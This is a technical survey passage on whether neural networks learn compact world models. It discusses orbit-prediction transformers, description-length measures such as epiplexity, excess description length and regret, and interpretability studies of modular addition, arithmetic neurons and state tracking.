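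The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the probe was trained on 10,000 trajectories from the original, more varied distribution. The controls also lack a probe on an untrained copy of the network, which might have scored well too. Narrow data also cannot explain the result of the larger experiment on force magnitudes, in which Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star and still recovered no sensible law.

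If fine-tuning gradually destroyed a good model of the state, stopping early should help. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps on Othello from 10 to 500. After 10 steps, the transformer had a slightly higher R-IB than after 500 (0.78 against 0.71) but a slightly lower D-IB (0.59 against 0.63). These results give little sign that fine-tuning destroys a good board model, though the orbit network might behave differently.

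The frozen probe provides only partial evidence of Newton's law. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from its predictions was 0.1/r², which omits both masses, plus a sine term that they regard as noise. An average error of 25 per cent is also large for a quantity that an exact law would determine. On the real solar system, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the force on Venus and an error of about 70 per cent for Uranus.

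Being able to read a force from a network's activations also does not show that the network uses that force to predict motion. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a model of a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The model encoded the exact state but updated it with a noisy rule. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but the model's predictions over 30 steps became steadily worse as the noise increased.

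Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On simulated supernovae, Internò and colleagues found that none of their networks predicted the next state well, and a probe on the best frozen network estimated the total energy with an average error of 140 per cent. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18 per cent, because the network had learned to estimate the energy from the new labels. For this reason, the inductive bias probe uses very small datasets and measures consistency instead of accuracy, but its results still combine the effects of the original training and the fine-tuning procedure.

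### Did predicting orbits require the force?

A network cannot be expected to learn a quantity that its training data do not reveal. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example. Suppose an object at distance r from a center is pulled inward with strength 1/r² under one law and r under another. At radius 1 both pulls equal 1, so an object starting there with sideways speed 1 follows the same circle under both laws. Data from that orbit cannot distinguish the laws, however plentiful or precise the data are. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

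The orbit network's training data was much more varied than this. It contained ellipses of many shapes and sizes, each with the star at a focus. A pull of strength r would put the star at the centre of the ellipse instead, so the positions do rule out that alternative.

They do not reveal the planet's mass, though. The planet's acceleration is

a = F/m₁ = G m₂ / r²,

from which m₁ has cancelled. In the simulation the planets did not attract one another, and none had more than a five-hundredth of its star's mass, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. A network could predict every position without ever representing the mass that it later needed to predict the force.

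Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the experiment on force magnitudes, they included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to determine the product of the masses. For the force vectors in our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. Both masses then cancel, and the magnitude is (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. So a missing mass can't explain the network's failure on that task.

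They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, moving around their common centre of mass, so that the ratio of their distances from it determines the ratio of their masses. The network still did poorly, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave m₁/eʳ. So the objection explains why a network might not have learned forces as such, but not why the network extrapolated so badly from the variables it did need.

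### A Kepler network and a Newton network

In the most detailed reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the network. They start with how it divides each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. Every token starts with a random vector, so before training, the vectors for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones. In the trained network that Vafa's group released, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

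Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker for a world model, because calculating a force requires an accurate distance. But the 0.86 figure describes only the network's first step. Later layers evidently compensate for much of the inaccuracy, since the network predicts positions very accurately and Internò and colleagues could read an approximate force from one of those layers.

Liu and colleagues first gave the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors accumulate when the network builds on its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better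 predictions than tokens for every training set size they tried.

The network still did not represent forces precisely, so they made a third change, giving it fewer past positions as input. They used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Positions the network can see | Force, R² | Ellipse parameters, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
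| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that the network with a short context is Newtonian and calculates forces, while the network with a long context is Keplerian and fits an ellipse to the path so far. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The long-context networks also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

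Part of the force result follows from the task. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

A network given only r(t) and r(t − Δt) has to supply the last term to predict well. The acceleration a(t) is a weighted sum of the two input positions and the output, so a linear probe can recover both components of the force from any network that predicts accurately and retains its inputs. The force's magnitude is not a weighted sum of these positions, so recovering it as well is better evidence. But every star in this dataset had the same mass, so the force was a fixed function of position and the network never had to infer a mass from the motion.

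An ellipse with the star at one focus takes three numbers to describe (its size, shape and orientation). If the star's mass is known, these numbers and the planet's current position and direction of travel determine the rest of the orbit. Liu and colleagues write that their Keplerian networks are "effectively memorizing the training distribution". This seems too harsh, because a rule for continuing ellipses also works for ellipses that were not in the training data. If the long-context network uses such a rule, it has a compact model of the orbits, but the model does not cover forces.

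Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, is less critical of the Kepler network and compares it to a person who can catch a ball without knowing any equations. On this view, several models can be equally good for a single task, but training on more varied tasks would favour Newton's. For example, Newton's laws also apply to chaotic motion, which ellipses can't describe. Liu also suggests restricting only some attention heads to the recent past, so that a network could calculate forces without losing access to earlier inputs.

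Liu and colleagues probed the networks' activations but did not fine-tune either network on new tasks, so these experiments do not test whether the networks would apply the law behind their training data to such tasks. The natural next experiment would be to give both networks a few force measurements from stars of different masses. If the probes have identified what each network generalises from, the short-context network should need far fewer measurements than the other to predict the rest.

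## How many bits of structure has a network learned?

The tests so far give evidence about whether a network encodes a state, uses it or generalises from it, but none directly measures how compact the learned model is. The two-part code offers a way to measure this by treating the network as the hypothesis H. L(H) should then be the size of what the network has learned, and L(D|H) is the network's total loss on the data, in bits. The loss is easy to compute, but L(H) is hard to measure.

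Counting the bits needed to store a network's weights overstates L(H). A million weights at 16 bits each take 16 million bits, even before training, when a random number generator has just produced them and the network has learned nothing. Anyone with the same generator, seed and network design could reproduce those initial weights from a few lines of code. Training then changes the weights by a fixed procedure, so any new information in them comes from the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error is worst for large networks trained on little data.

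### The area under the loss curve

The online code that Voita and Titov used for probes also works for a whole network, where researchers usually call it a prequential code. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way on each item after it is sent. Sending an item therefore takes as many bits as the network's loss on it just before training on it. The receiver ends up with all the data and an exact copy of the trained network without the sender transmitting any weights.

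The message therefore pays for both the data and the network. To separate them, one subtracts the number of bits that the same data would take with the final network:

model bits ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on item zᵢ. On a graph of loss against the amount of data seen, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

Suppose a network trains on a million tokens. Its loss is 3 bits per token for the first 100,000, 2 bits for the next 100,000 and 1.5 bits after that.

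| Tokens | Bits during training | Bits with the final network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Next 100,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Remaining 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| All | 1,700,000 | 1,500,000 | 200,000 |

The estimate is 200,000 bits. If the network has a million 16-bit weights, storing them would take 80 times as many.

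Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this subtraction is not rigorous. First, both code lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. Second, the theorem that justifies the subtraction proves only that a program of about this length exists, and that program might take far longer to run than the training did.

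A newer method, requential coding, avoids both problems. A fresh copy of the network (the student) trains on artificial tokens drawn from a teacher, usually a series of saved versions of a network trained on the real data. The sender transmits just enough for the receiver to reproduce those tokens. Apart from a small overhead, the number of bits sent equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's. If the student and teacher both give 0 and 1 equal probability, sending the next token takes almost no bits, so randomness in the data adds almost nothing to the code's length. The loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two correlated well across the datasets that Finzi and colleagues tested. Requential coding usually takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve method.

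### Slow learners get larger estimates

The area under the curve depends on how quickly the network learns as well as on what it finally learns. For the zero-one-random process, with every string starting from S0, an untrained network that gives 0 and 1 equal probability needs 30 bits to encode each 30-symbol string, and the best predictor needs 10. If a network makes no progress for 50 strings and then suddenly learns the cycle, the estimate is 50 × 20 = 1,000 bits, although the generator takes 12 bits to describe.

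An ideal learner could do much better by averaging the predictions of every machine that the 12-bit code can describe, at most 4,096 of them, and giving more weight to the machines that had predicted well so far. This average needs at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 more bits in total than the true machine, however many strings arrive. Both learners end with the same predictions, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 80.

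On natural data the estimate may never settle. Loss on text and images tends to fall as a power of the amount of data. If the loss after D tokens exceeds its floor by (D/D₀)^−β, with β between 0 and 1, the area above the final level is

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

which keeps growing with D. With β = 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the estimate by about 1.6. The same could happen with a simple generator. The excess loss of Farrugia-Roberts's Mess3 networks also fell roughly as a power of the number of training steps. If that power is below 1, their estimated bits would grow without limit, even though two numbers and a symmetry fully determine Mess3.

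### What a learner with limited computation can extract

Finzi and colleagues build these estimates into a definition. Among all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. They call |P*| the epiplexity of the data, and the second term, evaluated at P*, its time-bounded entropy. Ordinary (Shannon) entropy measures only unpredictability and assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Epiplexity measures the length of the model instead. Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "every string is equally likely" is a very short model. A string that repeats 01 forever has little of either.

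The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If such a program turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a little more. With unlimited time, a learner could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find the one that fits the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest, but a learner with realistic resources can do no better than guess each bit. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any efficient learner, the time-bounded entropy of n bits of such output is almost n, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

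So a network's failure to learn anything from some data is not evidence that the data lack a compact generator. Experiments with cellular automata show the same thing without cryptography. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so any rule takes 8 bits to specify. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

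| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Three generators with 8-bit rules gave very different results, so the number of bits a network learns is not an estimate of the generator's length.

A second experiment on rule 54 suggests that the extra bits describe a way of approximating the rule's results. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that cannot carry out 48 steps of the rule can still predict fairly well by learning the kinds of patterns and how they collide. Finzi and colleagues compared a transformer that predicts the final row directly with one that also writes out intermediate rows. As they increased the computing budget, the direct network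 predicted better and its epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly gave the shorter total code, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had probably learned to apply the rule itself. If so, the network that only approximated the rule's results had the higher bit count.

Extra bits can also come from inference that generating the data doesn't require. In another experiment, each example began with a table of transition probabilities for eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. When part of the table was missing, the network had to use the given probabilities and estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher in this case than when the table was complete or entirely missing. This result measures, in bits, the asymmetry that Shai and colleagues found between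 generating a process and predicting it.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written with either the moves first or the final board first. It is easy to work out the final board from the moves but hard to recover the moves from the board. With enough computation, the board-first order gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, networks trained on the two orders solved chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of data. They found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small colour images, where over 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail.

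The chess result fits the idea that more learned structure helps with new tasks, but it is one comparison, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high count does not guarantee useful structure. The count also does not show what the structure is. Rule 54 is the clearest case, since the count does not distinguish bits that describe a catalogue of moving patterns from bits that describe a rule that produces them.

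### Counting only what generalises

The loss-curve estimate assumes that the network sees each item once. If it goes over the same data many times, its final loss on those data may fall because it has memorised them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore subtract the final network's loss on new data:

EDL = Σᵢ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ) − n × L_test,

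where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, n the number of training examples and L_test the average loss on held-out examples.

Sending random binary labels for 1,000 examples takes about 1,000 bits. If the network later memorises all the labels, its training loss falls to zero, and subtracting that loss from the 1,000 bits would count all of them as learned. Excess description length subtracts the loss on new examples instead. Because the labels are random, that loss cannot fall below 1 bit per example, so the excess description length is about zero. It can be negative if memorising the labels makes the network confidently wrong on new examples.

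Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or draws out an ability it already has. They summarise results from a companion study of arithmetic and reasoning tasks, which used models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families with up to 14 billion parameters. As the dataset grew, the excess description length per token fell steadily when fine-tuning drew out an existing ability, but rose at first when it taught a new one.

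With small adapters, performance fell behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the task drew on existing abilities, and at more than 1 bit when it required new ones. First teaching the model a related skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation, cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100 and made the task look like one that draws on an existing ability. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the measure fell almost to zero.

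These results help interpret small counts. A model will show little excess description length if it learns to use a compact account of the task that it already contains, or if it fails to learn the task, so one also has to look at performance. The measure tracks what changes during a particular stage of training, starting from a particular network, not everything the network contains.

The mutual information between a label and the rule that determines it cannot exceed the label's entropy, so a yes-or-no label supplies at most 1 bit about the rule on average. Donoway and colleagues explain that one example may be enough to identify which of m possible rules applies, but they are wrong to state that the mutual information can reach log₂ m bits even when the label has little entropy. A single surprising label can take 10 bits to send, for example if only one of 1,024 equally likely rules allowed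 it, but surprises that large are correspondingly rare. A few examples can still be enough to identify the rule if the model had only a few rules to choose between.

### A theorem about regret

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the subtraction a firmer basis for networks that classify. They take the prequential code length of the training labels, subtract the code length of the same labels under the final network, and call the difference the regret, R.

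Their theorem compares R with a particular code for the trained weights θ. Imagine keeping the training inputs fixed, drawing new labels from the true process again and again, and training a network each time. Some weights would result often and others rarely. Let T(θ|x) be the probability of each outcome. An efficient code gives common outcomes short names, so θ takes −log₂ T(θ|x) bits. If the training procedure has no randomness of its own, then

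E[R] ≥ E[−log₂ T(θ|x)].

On average, then, the regret is at least the length of the weights in this code. If training involves randomness, this lower bound becomes the information that the weights carry about the labels.

The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would if they knew the weights, the inputs, the true process and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. The condition fails when the network underfits, or when the weights nearly identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network, because T has no known formula.

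The code also assumes knowledge of the process that produced the labels, so the right-hand side can never exceed the randomness left in the labels once the inputs are known. If each input determines its label, redrawing the labels changes nothing, so training always gives the same weights and they take zero bits to encode, however complex the rule they contain. The theorem therefore concerns what the weights record about the randomness in the labels, which is closer to memorisation than to the length of a learned model.

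Yang and colleagues then derive an upper limit on the number of test errors. For training without randomness, this limit excludes nothing. Their code has to specify which items were in the training set, and the bits this takes cancel the benefit. With three training items and two test items, for example, there are ten ways to choose the test set. If a labelling is wrong on exactly two of the five items, there is a 1 in 10 chance that both fall in the test set. The method rules out only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, and here the threshold is always less than 1 in 10, even with zero regret. It therefore cannot rule out that every test item is labelled wrongly. The same calculation works for any number of items.

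The argument has to rely more on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying depth, batch size and the strength of regularisation. On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on test and training images. A mutual-information estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss. Three severely underfitted CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot be interpreted as a length.

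Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. For the same training run,

R = EDL + n × (L_test − L_train),

so regret contains the gap in loss, multiplied by the number of training examples. It would be surprising if the two did not correlate. The result still has practical value, because regret needs no separate test set: each block of training data serves as new data before the network trains on it. Yang and colleagues conclude that compression in this sense does go with generalisation in networks that nearly fit their training labels. They have not tested transformers or language data.

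### Training for a short description

All these methods estimate a model's length after ordinary training, but the length can also be part of the training objective. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks to minimise the two-part total L(H) + L(D|H). They encoded each network's units, connections and weights explicitly, writing each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 therefore has a shorter code than 1117/50,000. The usual L1 and L2 penalties, on the absolute values and squares of weights, would penalise 1117/50,000 less because it is smaller.

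The data came from six artificial languages with known grammars, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, or correctly nested brackets. For each language, the starting population included a network that solved the task exactly. A genetic algorithm then mutated and selected networks under different objectives. The last four columns below give the final network's test loss relative to the theoretical optimum, in per cent.

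| Language | Exact network, bits | Network chosen for short description, bits | Short description | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +11.4 | +13.0 |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | +0.1 | +7.5 | +10.7 | +15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | +2.0 | +16.1 | +21.3 | +12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +7.0 |
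| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | +2.0 | +12.6 | +21.0 | +39.4 |

With the other objectives, the search moved away from exact solutions to networks that fitted accidents of the training sample. With the short-description objective, it kept the exact network or something close to it, and often found a much smaller one. Because the search included the exact networks from the start, the experiment shows that this objective preserves good solutions, but not that a search would find them unaided.

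The exact solution did not always give the best value of the objective, however. For two kinds of bracket, optimisation replaced an exact network of 579 bits with an approximate one of 327. The approximate network was 252 bits shorter and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the training data, so its total was shorter. The network for the fragment of English even gave zero probability to a symbol that could occur.

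This is how a two-part code should behave when data are scarce. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off in general terms. The cost of a model is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows in proportion to the number of examples N. A more complex model 2 becomes preferable to a simpler model 1 when

N > (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂),

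where L is the length of each model and d is the number of bits per example that its errors add. For the two kinds of bracket, the exact network would win with roughly 29 times as much training data. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and found that ordinary networks moved from simple to complex features in the order that the calculation predicts. A network trained on few data may therefore miss the generator because a cruder model really is the shorter description.

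Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, cannot minimise this kind of description length, because the length of a fraction does not change smoothly with its value. When Abudy and colleagues started networks at exact solutions for three of the languages and trained them by gradient descent on the ordinary objectives, the networks drifted away from those solutions. They tried only one strength for each penalty, so a weaker penalty might have caused less drift. Nobody has yet tried the short-description objective on transformers or on anything as large as a language model.

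### Do language models find programs?

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that good compression by a language model is weak evidence that it has found the programs behind its data. The paper's standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that averages over all programs consistent with the data and gives a program of length |p| a weight of 2^−|p|. The next-token objective has no such weighting and rewards matching the probabilities in the training data, whether the network does this with a short program or a huge collection of statistics.

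Zenil and colleagues accept that a trained network might contain algorithms. They tried to show experimentally that a model can be better at encoding the next symbol without being better at continuing the sequence. They picked 48 targets from a list of 11,250 simple generators of binary sequences and revealed the first 16 bits of each sequence. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits predicted the next 64 with 54 per cent accuracy and reproduced none of the 48 continuations exactly. A standard statistical compressor needed far fewer bits than the transformer to encode the next symbol, but it continued the sequences no more accurately. Averaging the predictions of all the listed generators that fitted the first 16 bits gave 75 per cent accuracy.

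The comparison is weak evidence about language models. The transformer had 16 bits of training data and no prior training, whereas the best methods were given the list of possible answers. Weighting the programs by length, which Zenil and colleagues consider essential, recovered only 5 of the 48 targets, while a simple statistical predictor recovered 6.

They also tested 26 versions of existing language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences built from three different digits. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of one tenth uses at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the code itself. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the excess was 4.5 bits for the best language model and 36.5 bits for the median one. Over 256 digits, the excess levelled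 off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models but kept growing for three others.

The steady growth is good evidence that those models are not averaging over a set of predictors that includes the simple code. But the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of one tenth. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1 in 8,192 could fall 13 bits behind, so the three best models could still be mixtures of this kind. Solomonoff induction is also a much stricter standard than having a compact generative model. A network that had learned only the zero-one-random cycle would have found a short program for its data but would fail this test completely.

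## Can the learned computation be written out as a short program or formula?

A bit count gives the size of what a network has learned but doesn't show what that is. Researchers can sometimes find both the size and the content by working out a short description of the network's computation, running it in place of the network (or one of its parts), and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. If the description takes L bits, and correcting it wherever it differs from the network takes another C bits, the shortest description of the network's behaviour is at most about L + C bits long. The search for a force law in the orbit network's predictions was one such attempt, but it used only the outputs. Most methods in this section also use the weights or activations.

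### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got every training pair right, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right.

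They found that the network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The first step of the network looks up the sines and cosines of these angles, and the later layers combine them using the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

where x and y are the angles for a and b, and the matching rule for sines. This amounts to rotating by one angle and then by the other. A full turn ends where it began, so subtracting 113 takes no extra work. Each possible answer c then gets the score

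Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would separate the correct answer from wrong ones poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

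Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing or removing parts of the network.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 of the 512 MLP neurons replaced by simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Output scores replaced by the five fitted cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Every other frequency removed from the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten directions for the five sines and cosines removed from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

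Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because any formula that adds correctly can have a low loss, regardless of how the network works. The stronger evidence is that the five cosines account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's own scores, and that the network fails without them.

The description is also short. Choosing five of the 56 possible frequencies takes 22 bits, and the five weights might take another 80, whereas a table of all the sums takes about 87,000 bits. The network has roughly 227,000 parameters, so by the capacity figures of Morris and colleagues, it could have stored that table several times over. But it didn't learn the shortest program, since "add, then subtract 113 if necessary" is shorter than a formula with cosines.

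### From memorised pairs to a rule

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only these frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and its training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it came to depend on those frequencies for the training pairs, although its loss on new pairs barely changed. From then until about pass 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the loss on new pairs dropped suddenly. The rule was therefore largely in place before that drop.

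Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so Nanda and colleagues think weight decay caused the switch from memorised answers to the rule. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks never switched.

Other networks have learned related solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network and confirmed it by intervening on the weights, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) builds on the analysis to study other group operations. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different circuits and simple one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Using that many frequencies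 need not make the description longer, since "use every frequency" is shorter than a list of five. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula to compare the network with.

### Ordinary arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar rule in four general language models and found a much messier computation. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token. Given "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy information about the numbers to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers kept only these components and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, the correct answer kept 96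 per cent of its normalised score. They tested this only on problems the model already answered correctly.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for most of those MLPs' effect on the answer. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such small increases combine to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern of this kind.

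They then switched neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the sums that fit that pattern by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and affected other sums less. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

These experiments show that the neurons matter, but they are weaker evidence that the patterns describe them correctly. A neuron counted as a match if its overlap with the pattern exceeded 60 per cent, and the researchers never replaced the neurons with their assigned rules, as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas. The rules also explain little about the model's mistakes. Sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, and the total push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker for the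 sums it got wrong.

If each rule took 30 bits to write down, 3,200 rules would take about 96,000 bits. A table of every sum up to 1,000 would take about five million bits, and a program for addition would take far fewer than the rules. Some of the rules may also belong together. A rule about the size of the result and a rule about its remainder could be parts of one method, much as different frequencies are in modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence for such frequencies in language models but think the frequencies explain only part of the mechanism.

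A later model shows some sign of the same approach. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Anthropic's Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

### Extracting an automaton, and why transformers can do without one

A finite automaton is another kind of short program. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) notes that tracking a finite set of states corresponds exactly to the regular languages, the class that finite automata recognise.

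A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this makes the network an automaton with infinitely many states. To extract a finite automaton, a researcher can run the network on many strings, group similar hidden states, and record which group follows which after each symbol. A network that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s should need only two groups. The extracted automaton has to agree with the network on new and longer strings, because small errors in the hidden state can build up until the state drifts into the wrong group. The researcher also needs to run the procedure on an untrained network as a control, because a similar procedure in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* sometimes did almost as well on an untrained network.

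Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can find the state after a long string even though it has too few layers to update the state once per symbol. Each symbol can be treated as a function that maps each state to the next one. For a walker on positions 1 to 5 that stays put when told to move past an end, "left" takes the five positions to 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, and "left, then right" takes them to 2, 2, 3, 4, 5. One layer can combine the functions for neighbouring symbols, the next can combine those pairs, and so on. After seven layers, each position in the string can summarise 128 symbols.

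Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer can tell whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s, using attention to count them and its MLP to convert the count into an answer. For other automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they are shuffled, no fixed number of layers is enough for every sequence length, unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false.

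Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output the states of 19 automata on strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But when the task was to track whether the number of 1s was odd or even, accuracy fell on strings that were longer or had a different proportion of 1s, whereas a recurrent network remained perfect. A network that counts the 1s would fail in this way, because 100 random bits almost never include more than 70 ones, which leaves almost no training examples for learning whether higher counts are odd or even.

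Such a network runs a different program from the generator's. The generator needs only two states for a string of any length, while the network needs a list of which counts are odd, and that list grows with the string. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to write out intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones. These transformers learned the step-by-step solution and handled the new strings.

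### Tracking shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for this pairwise method in language models they trained to track the order of three or five objects through 100 shuffles. They changed the first shuffle, which changed the final order, and then restored the original activations for the first part of the string at a single layer. The part they have to restore to recover the original final order should roughly double in length with each layer if the model combines shuffles in pairs, and grow by one position if it applies one shuffle per layer.

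They found the doubling pattern and no sign of step-by-step tracking. Some models also used a shortcut. Any order of the objects takes either an odd or an even number of swaps to reach, and these models computed which in their early layers. This ruled out half of the possible orders, and the models then used the pairwise method to choose among the rest. Changing only the order of the training data could determine whether a model learned the shortcut. Models without the shortcut generally handled longer strings than models with it, but both kinds failed abruptly at lengths not far beyond those in training.

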